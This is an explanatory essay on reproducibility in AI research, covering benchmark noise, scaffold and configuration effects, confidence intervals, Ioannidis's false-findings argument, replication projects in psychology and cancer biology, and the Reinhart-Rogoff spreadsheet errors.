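# Reproducibility and Transparency in AI Research, and the Risk of Misjudging What AI Can Do

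## What reproducibility is and why estimates of AI capability depend on it

Reproducibility is the degree to which people who did not conduct a study can obtain its result. Most results in artificial intelligence (AI) research are measurements of computer programs, so a second team should be able to check them easily by running the same program on the same data and comparing the output. But outsiders often lack the code, the data, the test settings or the program itself. Some researchers argue that this slows the field down and leads people to overestimate or underestimate what AI systems can do. These errors matter most when a company or government relies on such an estimate to decide whether a system is safe.

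### Rerun, replication and a tangle of names

A rerun repeats a study with its original code, data and settings, while a replication tests the same claim independently, with a new implementation or new data. Gundersen's *Improving reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity* explains how much evidence each provides. For example, if a second team runs the same code for sorting pictures of cats and dogs on the same pictures and gets the same labels, it learns little more than that the result holds on another computer. If the team writes its own code, collects its own pictures and reaches the same conclusion, the claim deserves much more trust, though this takes much more work.

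Transparency means disclosing what outsiders need for either check: data, code, model version, settings and full results. Disclosure makes the checks possible, but someone still has to carry them out.

Researchers use "reproducibility" and "replicability" in opposite senses, which can confuse anyone reading across the literature. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024) describe three usages in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* Some writers treat the two words as synonyms. Others call a rerun "reproducibility" and a fresh test with new data "replicability", and others swap those labels. In a survey they cite from a parallel-computing conference, only 32% of respondents said they could tell the terms apart.

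Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, a workshop paper on AI policy, say they follow the swapped usage, but their definitions differ slightly from it. They use "replicability" for repeating a study with independently built materials in the original experimental setup, and "reproducibility" for doing so in a changed setup. Neither term covers simply rerunning a study with its original materials.

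The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed. In 2020 its publications board swapped the definitions of "Results Reproduced" and "Results Replicated" to match usage in other sciences, according to ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). "Reproduced" now means that a different team got the result using the authors' own materials. Before the change, it meant that the team had got the result without them. ACM did not alter the documents it had already badged, so the same word on a paper from 2019 and on one from 2021 can mean opposite things. ACM's page of superseded definitions, *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), is also inconsistent, because it defines "reproducibility" as involving the author's own materials but requires doing without them for the "Results Reproduced" badge. When a source reports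 that a result was "reproduced", it is therefore worth checking who ran what, and with whose code.

### How people estimate what a model can do

A capability estimate is a judgement, based on tests or use, of what an AI system can do. The system is built around a model, a program that gets its behaviour from training. During training, a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model's output fits a set of examples called the training data. Testers then try the model on different examples, called the test data, because a model trained on the test answers may only be reproducing them. Leakage occurs when information from the test reaches the model anyway, and it inflates the score.

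A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In each of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, the model has to fix a reported fault in a real software project, and automated tests check whether it succeeded. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions. A score means little on its own, so researchers compare it with a baseline, the existing method that a new one is supposed to beat. Changing the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training or test run, can also change a score greatly. Desai and colleagues cite an experiment in which Pham and colleagues trained LeNet5, a small image-recognition network, 16 times with identical settings and different seeds. Their accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 99.0% across the 16 trained models.

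The configuration is everything besides the model that affects a score: the prompt (the wording of the instruction), the tools, the reasoning setting, the number of attempts, and the surrounding software. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, compared four public programs for administering GPQA Diamond and found that they differed in prompt wording and in temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. These differences made little difference on such a simple test. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss averaged between 74% and 80% across the settings Epoch AI tried, and because the test has 198 questions, chance alone could produce a spread that large.

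The test setup matters far more when the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools. An agent runs in a scaffold, or harness, which is the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its commands. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. Google DeepMind's model card for *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, at 64.7% in a standard harness and 77.3% in OpenAI's own.

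Even the amount of memory available during a test can affect a model's score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports results for one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six computing resource settings. The model scored 6 points higher with unlimited resources than under the strictest limit. On one task, some models start by installing a large set of statistical libraries, and under a tight limit the machine runs out of memory before the model writes any of its solution.

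Elicitation is the effort testers make, through the configuration, to bring out the best a model can do. The right amount depends on the purpose. A tester who wants to rank models can give them all the same plain scaffold, but one who wants to know the most they can do has to give each model the best tools available, which makes the scores harder to compare. The number of attempts alone can change the score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran DeepSWE-preview, an open coding model, ten times through SWE-bench Verified. They estimated that it solves 34.4% of the tasks in a single attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% on all five. The 52.9% is more relevant to an attacker who can retry without penalty, and the 15.5% to a firm that wants repairs done unattended.

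So a score describes a model in a particular configuration, not AI in general. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports its coding results this way, with 70 for "Fable 5.1 in Claude Code" and 67 for GPT-6 Astra in Codex. Rankings also depend on the choice of tasks. On the same firm's general Intelligence Index, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored five points higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports the reverse order on Epoch AI's index, which has its own scale. Astra scored 166 and Fable 5.1 scored 164, with Astra ahead in mathematics and behind in software engineering.

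### What 80% on 500 tasks is worth

Suppose a model solves 80% of 500 tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes to treat the tasks as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones. Another draw would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error is the typical size of that difference. For a proportion p on n tasks it is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/500) ≈ 0.018,

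or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which makes about 3.5 points. The model's success rate on the whole pool could plausibly be anything from 76.5% to 83.5%.

Comparing two such models is harder, because both scores vary by chance. If the errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √2 × 1.8, or about 2.5 points, and a lead would have to reach 5 points to fall outside the interval. Miller points out that subtracting the scores task by task removes some of this noise, because two models tend to do worse on the same tasks. If the models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.8 points, and the lead has to exceed 3.5 points.

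Many announced leads are too small to be statistically significant. Google DeepMind lists four models from three companies on SWE-bench Verified, at 80.8%, 80.6%, 80.0% and 79.6%. Even the widest of these gaps, 1.2 points, would be significant only if the correlation between the two models' results exceeded about 0.94. At a correlation of 0.5, the benchmark would need roughly 4,300 tasks for a gap of that size to be significant. Readers cannot calculate the actual correlation from a table of totals, because that takes each model's result on each task. Publishing those results would settle whether the gaps are significant.

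People who announce a lead on the 500 tasks usually mean that the model is better at programming, so the choice of tasks adds uncertainty to their claim. If they claim only that the model does better on those 500 tasks, the only uncertainty left is the variation from run to run.

Sampling error is also only a lower bound on the uncertainty in a score. Miller found that where questions come in related groups, such as several about one passage of text, the true standard error can be three times the one calculated by treating questions as independent. Using a second model to grade the answers adds more error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, calculates that the usual standard errors in his applications were 53% to 70% too small because they ignored the choice of grading model and the wording of its prompt. Differences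 in configuration add further uncertainty, and Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points on agentic benchmarks until the testers have documented and matched their setups.

Even so, scores are still often reported without any measure of uncertainty. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Rankings in late 2026 also depend on gaps of a few points. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra in second place, about two points above Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. That index combines many tests, so the calculation for 500 tasks does not apply to it directly. Scores from different months may not be comparable either. GPT-6 Astra had 61 points in September but was tied with a model at 57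 in November, presumably because the tests in the index had changed.

### Disclosed, repeatable, valid

A result is open if its authors have disclosed how they got it, reproducible if others can repeat it, and valid if the score measures the ability people take it to measure. These are separate properties, so knowing whether a result is open is not enough to judge whether it is sound.

Disclosing how a result was produced does not guarantee that it can be repeated. Bjarnason and colleagues named their models, scaffolds and settings, and ran each of twelve setups ten times without changing anything. The best and worst runs of each setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes chance, did not help, because small differences in how the hardware orders and rounds its arithmetic still alter the output. Two runs diverge early, often within the first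 few percent of the text, and then lead to different solutions. A reported gain of two or three points, based on one run per task, may therefore be due to chance.

A result can also be repeatable but not valid. In *What is a claim in ML-oriented research*, Jessica Hullman describes how Kapoor and Narayanan reran four political-science studies in which machine learning had predicted civil wars better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. They reproduced all four published rankings, but each depended on leakage that nobody could have found from the text of the papers alone. Once the leakage was corrected, machine learning still did better in only one of the studies.

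Validity can fail without any such mistake. Bean and colleagues break a benchmark into the phenomenon of interest, the task that stands in for it, the metric that scores the task and the claim that people then make. Validity can fail at any step from one to the next. For example, questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score on them is poor evidence about harder sums. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capability index on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Both fell short of the standard the group sets for an employee.

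A result can also be valid when the system behind it is undisclosed. GPT-6 Astra is a closed model, meaning that OpenAI sells access to it but keeps the model itself private. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. A mathematician can check a proof line by line without knowing anything about the system that found it, though secrecy can still leave open how many attempts failed first and how much people helped.

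### The argument and its premises

The case that weak reproducibility distorts both research and the public picture of AI runs as follows.

1. When outsiders cannot check results, errors in them persist.
2. Publication and marketing select for impressive results, so many of the surviving errors flatter the system.
3. Weak testing hides abilities, so other errors run the opposite way.
4. Researchers and governments act on the resulting estimates.
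5. Therefore research goes in wrong directions, and people misjudge capability, too high in some cases and too low in others.

The first four statements are empirical, and any of them could be false or only partly true. Even the claim that errors persist, which sounds almost self-evident, could be wrong, because a field may have other ways of catching them. A commenter on Hullman's post says a friend in machine learning told them that nobody in that field believes a claim until several laboratories have reproduced it. The commenter found this less comforting because, in their view, promotion committees care more about publication. The evidence needed is a count of how many results fail when someone does check.

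Researchers have a clear incentive for selection because, as Hullman observes, they benefit from tuning their own model carefully but not from doing the same for the baseline. There is evidence, however, that this incentive doesn't distort published numbers. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA scores for models released between 2023 and 2025 with its own runs and found that most agreed closely. But GPQA is one of the easiest benchmarks to rerun, so this agreement is weak evidence about agentic tests, where the developer picks the scaffold.

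A test can easily hide a model's abilities by accident. In one case that Epoch AI traced, a hosting service never received the setting for how hard gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels. A tester who missed this would have published too low a score for the highest level. Researchers would need to count how often such errors reach estimates that people rely on.

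Developers do act on the estimates. Google DeepMind uses test results to decide whether a model has reached a "critical capability level", its term for a threshold at which severe harm becomes a real risk. There is less evidence that governments act on them. Even if all four premises hold, they don't establish how much damage the errors do. Errors in opposite directions might partly cancel, or they might affect estimates of different abilities and leave people wrong about both.

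Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams define a research field's signal-to-noise ratio as the number of papers with genuine, reproducible insights compared with the number with irreproducible findings. They contend that the ratio is needlessly low in AI and that policymakers suffer for it. They describe a loop in which policymakers do not demand better standards, so the ratio falls. The professionals who advise policymakers then struggle to tell what AI systems can do and which risks deserve priority, and the resulting policy is too weak to hold AI research to account. Companies can exploit the confusion because they know more about their systems than regulators do. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams want policymakers to break the loop by requiring measures such as preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they know the results.

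The loop is plausible, but they never measure the ratio. They count publications instead. Papers in information and computer science, a category that includes all of computing, grew by 72% between 2019 and 2024, from 475,933 to 818,642 a year, while the six other fields in their table grew by 12% to 34%. These counts don't show what share of the papers is wrong. To compare reproducibility across fields, they place each field on a scale by judgement, drawing on earlier surveys and replication studies, and they say the resulting figures are only "indicative". For replicability in AI, they use the number of papers at one conference that mention GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Shared code makes a rerun possible, but replication as they define it requires someone else to write their own code.

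A ratio over all papers may also be the wrong thing to measure, because ministers' advisers do not sample the literature at random. If policy follows a few prominent results and companies' own announcements, whether those are right matters much more than how many other papers are wrong. A list of the AI findings that have influenced policy, with a check of each, would be better evidence. The one case that Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams trace from a faulty finding to government policy comes from economics.

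## 2005 to 2021: how psychology, medicine and economics found that many results did not hold

In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) worked out from theory how many published findings should be expected to fail, a decade before anyone had a good public count of how many do. He wrote about medicine, but his reasoning applies to any field that tests hypotheses and publishes the ones that pass. It also explains how a literature can fill with errors even when every researcher is honest.

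### How many positive findings are true

In this argument, a positive finding is a statistically significant result. Researchers usually call a result significant when data at least as extreme would occur no more than 5% of the time if the effect did not exist. That 5% is the false-positive rate, α. The false-negative rate, β, is the chance that a study misses a real effect, and the study's power, 1 − β, is the chance that it detects one. R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those a field tests.

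If researchers test c hypotheses, cR/(R + 1) of them are true and c/(R + 1) are false. The studies detect a share 1 − β of the true ones and wrongly "detect" a share α of the false ones. Dividing the true positives by all the positives gives the share of positive findings that are true, or positive predictive value (PPV). The factor c/(R + 1) cancels, which leaves

PPV = (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α).

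If a field has one true hypothesis for every ten false ones (R = 0.1), then 100 of every 1,100 hypotheses it tests are true. With power of 0.8, its researchers detect 80 of the 100 true effects. They also get 50 false positives, 5% of the 1,000 false hypotheses. So 80 of their 130 positive findings are true, a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 62%. If the studies are small and power is only 0.2, they detect 20 true effects but still get 50 false positives, and the PPV falls to about 29%. Small studies are better known for missing true effects, but their positive findings are also less likely to be true.

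Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, gets the same numbers more simply by multiplying the odds before the study, R, by (1 − β)/α. At power of 0.8, a positive result multiplies the odds by 16, from 0.1 to 1.6, which is again a probability of 62%.

All of this assumes complete and straightforward reporting. Ioannidis then adds a bias term, u, the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers present as positive anyway, for instance because they tried several outcome measures and published the one that worked. The formula becomes

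PPV = ((1 − β)R + uβR) / (R + α − βR + u − uα + uβR).

In the example with power of 0.8, setting u at 0.1 adds 2 true positives (a tenth of the 20 missed effects) and 95 false positives (a tenth of the 950 correct negatives). The PPV drops from 62% to 36%. If u were 1, researchers would report every hypothesis as confirmed. The PPV would then be 9%, the share of hypotheses that were true to begin with, so a reported finding would tell readers nothing about whether its hypothesis was true.

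Competition has a similar effect. Suppose ten teams test each hypothesis and a finding is reported if any one of them gets a positive result. By Ioannidis's formula for this case, the PPV in the example is about 20% even without bias, because a false hypothesis has a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests. Requiring replication has the opposite effect, as Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) point out in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*. If a finding counts only when two independent studies both get it, the PPV in the example rises from 62% to 96%. With a bias of 0.1 in each study it rises only to 76%, so replication is much better at screening out false findings when the people replicating have no stake in the answer.

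Ioannidis expected a smaller share of findings to be true in fields where methods are still experimental and researchers report only their "best" results, and he gave artificial intelligence as an example.

The weakness of the argument is that nobody had measured R or u, so Ioannidis had to assume values. His PPV estimates range from about 85% for a well-run randomized trial of a treatment with an even chance of working, through about 20% for well-powered exploratory epidemiology, down to 0.1% for searches that test tens of thousands of genes to find a few that matter. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a critique also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agree that there are more false claims than many people suspect, but they call the proof partly circular because the model assumes a severe discount on the evidence that any study can provide. Ioannidis (2007) replies that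 his equations work for any significance threshold, and that even without bias the PPV probably stays below 50% for most research that is neither randomized nor large. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* points out that the model also sorts hypotheses into true and false, whereas a real effect can be too small to matter without being zero. Researchers could not settle these questions with more algebra and had to repeat the studies.

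### A hundred psychology experiments, repeated

In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, the Open Science Collaboration (2015), with 270 contributing authors, repeated 100 studies that three leading psychology journals had published in 2008. By default, each team repeated the last experiment in an article, so that nobody could pick an easy target. The teams asked the original authors for materials and comments, registered their plans publicly, and recruited enough participants for an average statistical power of 92%, assuming the original effects were as large as reported.

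Of the 97 original studies that had claimed an effect, 35 (36%) gave a significant result in the same direction when repeated. About 89 would have done so if all the effects had been real and as large as reported. The average effect size, measured as a correlation from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one), fell from 0.403 to 0.197. Half of the effects in cognitive psychology replicated, compared with a quarter in social psychology.

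The share of original effects that were real depends on the replications' statistical power as well as their 36% success rate. Replications with 92% power should detect nearly every real effect, so a 36% success rate would imply that a little under 40% of the original effects were real. But the teams calculated power from the published effect sizes, and if those were inflated, the actual power was lower. At 50% power, the same success rate would imply that about 70% of the effects were real, though smaller than published. The finding that effects shrank is therefore firmer than the success rate.

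Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"*, argued that the data are consistent with reproducibility being "quite high". They objected mainly that many of the replications were different experiments. One original study had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, and the replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. They estimated how much failure such differences cause using Many Labs, a project in which 36 laboratories repeated the same set of studies. Only 65.5% of the laboratories' results fell within the confidence intervals of the other laboratories' results for the same study. They inferred that about a third of the Collaboration's replications should have failed even if every original effect was real. They also found that replications succeeded 59.7% of the time when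 the original authors had endorsed the plan in advance, and 15.4% of the time when they had not.

*Response to Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"* (Anderson, Bahník and colleagues, 2016) notes that the original authors had recommended or endorsed three of the six differences that Gilbert and colleagues cited as examples, and that a fourth study on the list had replicated successfully. In about half of the "failures" in the Many Labs comparison, the second effect was larger than the first. Random differences between laboratories would produce that pattern, but 83% of the Collaboration's replications found smaller effects. Authors with private doubts about a finding might also have been less willing to endorse an attempt to repeat it. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the data allowed both optimistic and pessimistic readings and that neither was yet warranted.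 In *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment*, Gilbert, King and colleagues said they were delighted with this concession.

*Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) tested the endorsement question. It took ten of the eleven studies whose original authors had raised concerns about the replication plans beforehand, revised the plans, and put them through formal peer review. Several laboratories then ran the old and new versions of each study, typically with about 1,300 participants per study. The median effect was 0.04 with the old plans and 0.05 with the new ones, compared with 0.37 in the original papers. Ten studies is a small number, and for 18 others the original researchers had never replied to the request for an endorsement. Still, if bad design explained the failures, fixing it should have helped these ten studies most, and it made almost no difference.

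The 36% success rate that people remember is near the bottom of the range. Ebersole and colleagues list six other large projects in the social and behavioural sciences with success rates from 30% to 78%. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) gives a pooled rate of 64% across 307 psychology replications, with effects about two-thirds of their original size. These projects chose their studies in different ways, so no single rate describes the field.

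### Cancer biology: most of the experiments could not be run

In laboratory medicine, the first alarming numbers came from two drug companies. Bayer reported replicating 25% of the promising findings it tested, and Amgen reported 11%. Both companies cited proprietary concerns and released very little about which studies had failed or how they had tested them, so outsiders could not check the failures.

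From 2013 to 2020, the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology publicly tried to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) report in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* that plans for 87 experiments passed peer review, and that laboratories started 76 and completed 50, from 23 papers. The project therefore completed 26% of the experiments it set out to repeat. This is not a success rate for replication, because the project did not establish whether the other 143 results would replicate.

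Much of the difficulty came from missing information. The project needed to calculate the size of each original effect to choose a large enough sample, but the necessary data were public for only 4 of the 193 experiments. For 68%, the team could not get any data even after asking. The papers did not describe any of the 193 experiments fully enough for the team to write a protocol without contacting the original authors, who were unhelpful or silent for 32% of the experiments, though some were extremely generous with their time. Many experiments also depended on special cell lines, mice or antibodies. One laboratory agreed to share a piece of engineered DNA, but after more than a year of legal paperwork the replicators gave up and made their own.

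The laboratories then ran into biological problems. Two-thirds of the 76 experiments they started needed changes to a protocol that experts had already approved, and the laboratories could fully make those changes in only 41% of such cases. In one experiment, the cancer cells had to carry a particular gene. The team tried repeatedly, with new cells and with advice from the original authors, but never got enough cells to carry it, and stopped when the costs mounted. The original paper's claim, about starving tumours of their blood supply, went untested. The project also dropped some workable experiments to save money for others that were further along, so the 26% partly reflects its budget.

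The 50 completed experiments yielded 158 effects to compare. For effects that the original papers had reported as positive, the median replication effect was 85% smaller. Of the 97 positive effects with enough numerical data to test, 42 (43%) were significant again in the same direction, and seven were significant in the opposite direction. Errington and colleagues would have expected about 87% to be significant in the same direction if the originals and replications were consistent. They also counted an effect as replicated if it met at least three of five pass-or-fail criteria. By that measure, 51 of 112 effects (46%) replicated, including 40% of the positive effects and 80% of the 15 "null" effects, where the original paper had reported finding no effect.

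Four of those 15 null effects became significant in the replication. That is too few to generalize from, but it bears on how often preclinical research rejects good treatments. In *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, Kane and Kimmelman (2021) say the project left this question open. They compare preclinical research to a diagnostic machine that picks out treatments to test in patients. The project showed that many findings the machine passes do not hold up, but no one knows how many good treatments it rejects, because researchers rarely recheck negative results.

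Later replication rates have not been much higher. In 2025 the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative reported valid replications of 47 laboratory experiments in *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*. Between 15% and 45% of them succeeded, depending on the criterion for success.

### A spreadsheet, 90% debt and austerity

In economics, the best-known failure was a paper that politicians often cited. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff's "Growth in a Time of Debt" (2010) sorted 20 advanced economies, year by year from 1946 to 2009, into four groups by their public debt relative to gross domestic product (GDP). Average growth was around 3% to 4% a year in the three groups with lower debt and −0.1% in the group with debt above 90% of GDP.

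According to the commentator Mike Konczal, quoted by the World Economic Forum (2013), critics complained from the start that Reinhart and Rogoff had not released the data behind their results. Reinhart and Rogoff had posted historical data for each country, but had not said exactly which series, years and methods they used. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, could not reproduce the published numbers from those files. They asked for the working spreadsheet, received it on 4 April 2013, and posted their critique eleven days later, about three years after Reinhart and Rogoff's paper began circulating.

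The spreadsheet showed several problems. A formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, which dropped Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Reinhart and Rogoff had also left out the first years after the Second World War for Australia, Canada and New Zealand without saying so, although they kept those years for the United States, whose economy was mostly shrinking at the time. And they took one average per country and then averaged the countries. After the exclusions, New Zealand had a single year above 90%, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. That one year counted as much as Britain's 19 years of high debt, in which growth averaged 2.4%. (A copying slip then turned the −7.6% into −7.9%.)

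| Public debt as a share of GDP | Growth as published | Growth as recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| 30–60% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| 60–90% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Above 90% | −0.1% | 2.2% |

Together, the missing years and the weighting lowered the growth figure far more than the Excel formula error for which the case is usually remembered. Herndon and colleagues tested each problem separately and found that any one of the three lowers average growth at debt above 90% of GDP from 2.2% to 1.9%. The missing years and the weighting together lower it to 0.3%, even without the formula error, because they give a seventh or an eighth of the total weight to New Zealand's one bad year. Removing New Zealand from the published calculation, with the other errors left in, gives an average of 1.2%.

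So the result depended mostly on choices that someone could at least try to defend. Herndon and colleagues concede that 19 consecutive British years are not 19 independent pieces of evidence, which could justify giving them less than 19 times the weight of one year. But they object that Reinhart and Rogoff gave no justification for their weighting. In *Debt and growth*, Reinhart acknowledges the coding error, but she and Rogoff defended the rest. *Reinhart and Rogoff respond to criticism* points out that even on the corrected figures, growth above 90% is little more than half of what it is at the lowest debt levels, and that this is not far from the medians in their original paper. The corrected table does still show slower growth at high debt, though slow growth also causes debt, since recessions cut tax revenue. But it no longer shows a sharp drop in growth at 90%, which was what made the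 paper useful to people arguing for immediate cuts.

It is much harder to say whether the paper changed policy. The 2013 budget plan of Paul Ryan, then a Republican congressman, cited the paper as its only evidence on what high debt does to growth and called that evidence "conclusive". The House of Representatives passed the plan. George Osborne, the British finance minister, and Olli Rehn, the European Commission's top economic official, also often cited Reinhart and Rogoff's work. The economist Paul Krugman wrote that the paper may have had more immediate influence on public debate than any other in the history of economics. Reinhart and Rogoff dismissed this claim as "wild hyperbole" in a letter to him. They say in *Debt, Growth, and Reality* (2013) that they never advocated austerity in a deep financial crisis. The journalist Megan McArdle, quoted in The Week's *The tanking economy*,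 thought the paper had "zero actual effect on policy".

Krugman's account partly supports her. In *The Excel Depression* he writes that policymakers turned to austerity "because they wanted to" and used the research as an excuse. A month after the errors came out, The Christian Science Monitor's *EU austerity hawks shrug off criticism of flawed academic paper* (2013) found hardly any change in European policy. This is weak evidence, because governments rarely reverse a budget in a month, but it fits Krugman's account better than the idea that the paper was driving policy. The citations prove that politicians used the number, but not that anyone would have chosen differently without it. The same problem applies to any claim that a faulty result misled a government.

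### Do the reforms work?

Reformers in these fields have mostly tried to reduce the bias term, u. Preregistration stops researchers from quietly switching to an analysis that gives a positive result. With a registered report, the journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever it finds, so the journal's preference for positive results can't affect the decision. Fischbacher and Wolff (2023) tried this format at an economics journal, and in *Symposium "Pre-results review"* they regard that preference as the central problem. Data-sharing rules let others redo the analysis, which is all that Herndon and colleagues needed.

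*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared psychology's registered reports with a sample of its ordinary papers. The first hypothesis tested was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Researchers would need excellent judgement and very large samples to be right 96% of the time, so a large part of that figure must come from selection. The format may not explain the whole difference, however, because researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas or for replications of findings they already doubt, and either would lower the rate of positive results.

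The cancer project, which used registered reports throughout, shows what advance commitment does. In one case the replicators could not get all of the original cell lines, and the reviewers who approved the plan raised no concern about substitutes. When the results failed to match the original, reviewers seriously objected to the substitutes and asked for the result to be labelled "inconclusive". The replicators declined, and the study was published anyway. The journal, eLife, accepted 17 of the project's 18 complete replication studies.

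Data sharing has had more modest results. *Analytic reproducibility in articles receiving open data badges* covers 25 articles that received open data badges from the journal *Psychological Science*. Using the shared data, reviewers could reproduce the published numbers for 36% of the articles on their own and for another 24% with the authors' help. Most of the difficulties came from vague descriptions of the analysis, and the remaining errors did not seem to affect any article's conclusions.

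There is little evidence for or against most other reforms. *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research*, a 2025 review, lists 69 proposed measures and found no eligible study of 52 of them. Only 15 studies had directly examined whether a reform made results easier to reproduce or replicate. Some critics who accept that the crisis is real expect the measures to backfire. *Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis* (2024) applies Campbell's law, that people learn to game any indicator that decides their rewards, to preregistration badges.

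An embarrassing retraction in September 2024 gave such critics some support. *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable*, published by Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues in 2023, had reported that four laboratories using preregistration, large samples and full disclosure replicated their own new discoveries at a very high rate. The journal's editors found that the authors, several of whom were leaders of the reform movement, had described their analyses as preregistered when the ones behind the headline claim were not. The retraction doesn't show that the reforms fail, but it removed what had looked like the best direct evidence that they succeed. It also shows that outsiders have to check claims of preregistration, which they could do in this case because the records were public.

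### What carries over to AI

Results should be far easier to check in AI than in cancer biology. A cancer laboratory needs the right mice and cells, and the project's replications took an average of 197 weeks from choosing a paper to publication. Someone who has a model's files, the test and the code needs only a suitable computer. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs still differ by a few points, but anyone with these materials can repeat a run ten times and measure the spread, which would be expensive with mice. Machine-learning researchers have nevertheless found many failures in their own field, which suggests that the obstacles there are less technical than in biology.

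One obstacle to reproducing AI results is ownership of the models. A closed model is like a cell line that its owner won't share, except that outsiders can usually pay to use the model until the owner changes or withdraws it. The closest precedent is probably the Bayer and Amgen reports, in which companies announced a conclusion that mattered to a whole field but withheld the evidence.

AI research also leaves less time for replication than psychology does. A psychologist in 2012 could repeat an experiment from 2008 on similar people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Artificial Analysis benchmarked in September 2026, had a successor by November. A check that takes even one year would often arrive after most users had moved on to another model. It would still help test a claim about a training method, which may outlast any one model, but it would come too late to inform the decision whether to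 release that model.

These statistics apply only partly to AI. Developers seldom test a hypothesis against a 5% threshold; they rank systems by score, so there is no α to put in the PPV formula. But reporting only the best result is misleading in AI too. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good configurations on a 500-task benchmark, each of which would solve 80% of tasks in the long run, and publishes the best score. Each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the errors are independent, the best score will be more than 3 points too high on average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 because the configurations face the same tasks, the excess is about 2.4 points. Many of the leads that companies announce are smaller than that, and a reader who sees one score cannot know whether it was the only attempt or the best of 20. Fixing the configuration before the test would remove the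 problem, for the same reason that preregistration helps in psychology, and reformers have proposed doing this in AI.

Of the findings from these fields, the direction of the errors may apply least to AI. In psychology and cancer research almost everyone gains from a positive result, so Ioannidis could reasonably treat "reverse bias", the burying of real effects, as the rarer problem. An AI developer gains from a high score on a programming test, but from a low score on a test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

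## 2016 to 2024: machine learning finds that its own results often do not repeat

People have hoped for decades that computers would make experiments easy to repeat. In 1992 the geophysicists Claerbout and Karrenbach proposed publishing research on CD-ROM, with a button on every figure that would run the experiment behind it. Gundersen describes a similar ideal for AI, in which code automates the whole experiment and it makes no difference who presses the button. But *Artificial intelligence faces reproducibility crisis*, a 2018 news article in the journal *Science*, reported that researchers were struggling to reproduce many key results because authors had not published their code and the outcome of training was sensitive to its exact conditions.

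Having the code is not always enough either. In a magazine column, Gundersen reports that Collberg and Proebsting tried to run the code behind 402 papers on computer systems. They succeeded for 32.3% of the papers, or 48.3% after contacting the authors. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone managed to make an algorithm give the same result every time on one graphics processor. It was just as consistent on another computer, but the result was completely different.

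### What the authors of 400 papers left out

In *State of the Art*, Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018) measured how much authors reported about their methods, data and experiments. They took 100 papers from each of four meetings of IJCAI and AAAI, two leading AI conferences, held between 2013 and 2016, and kept the 325 that reported experiments. For each paper, they answered 16 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the authors stated the problem, shared the test data, released the code or listed the hardware.

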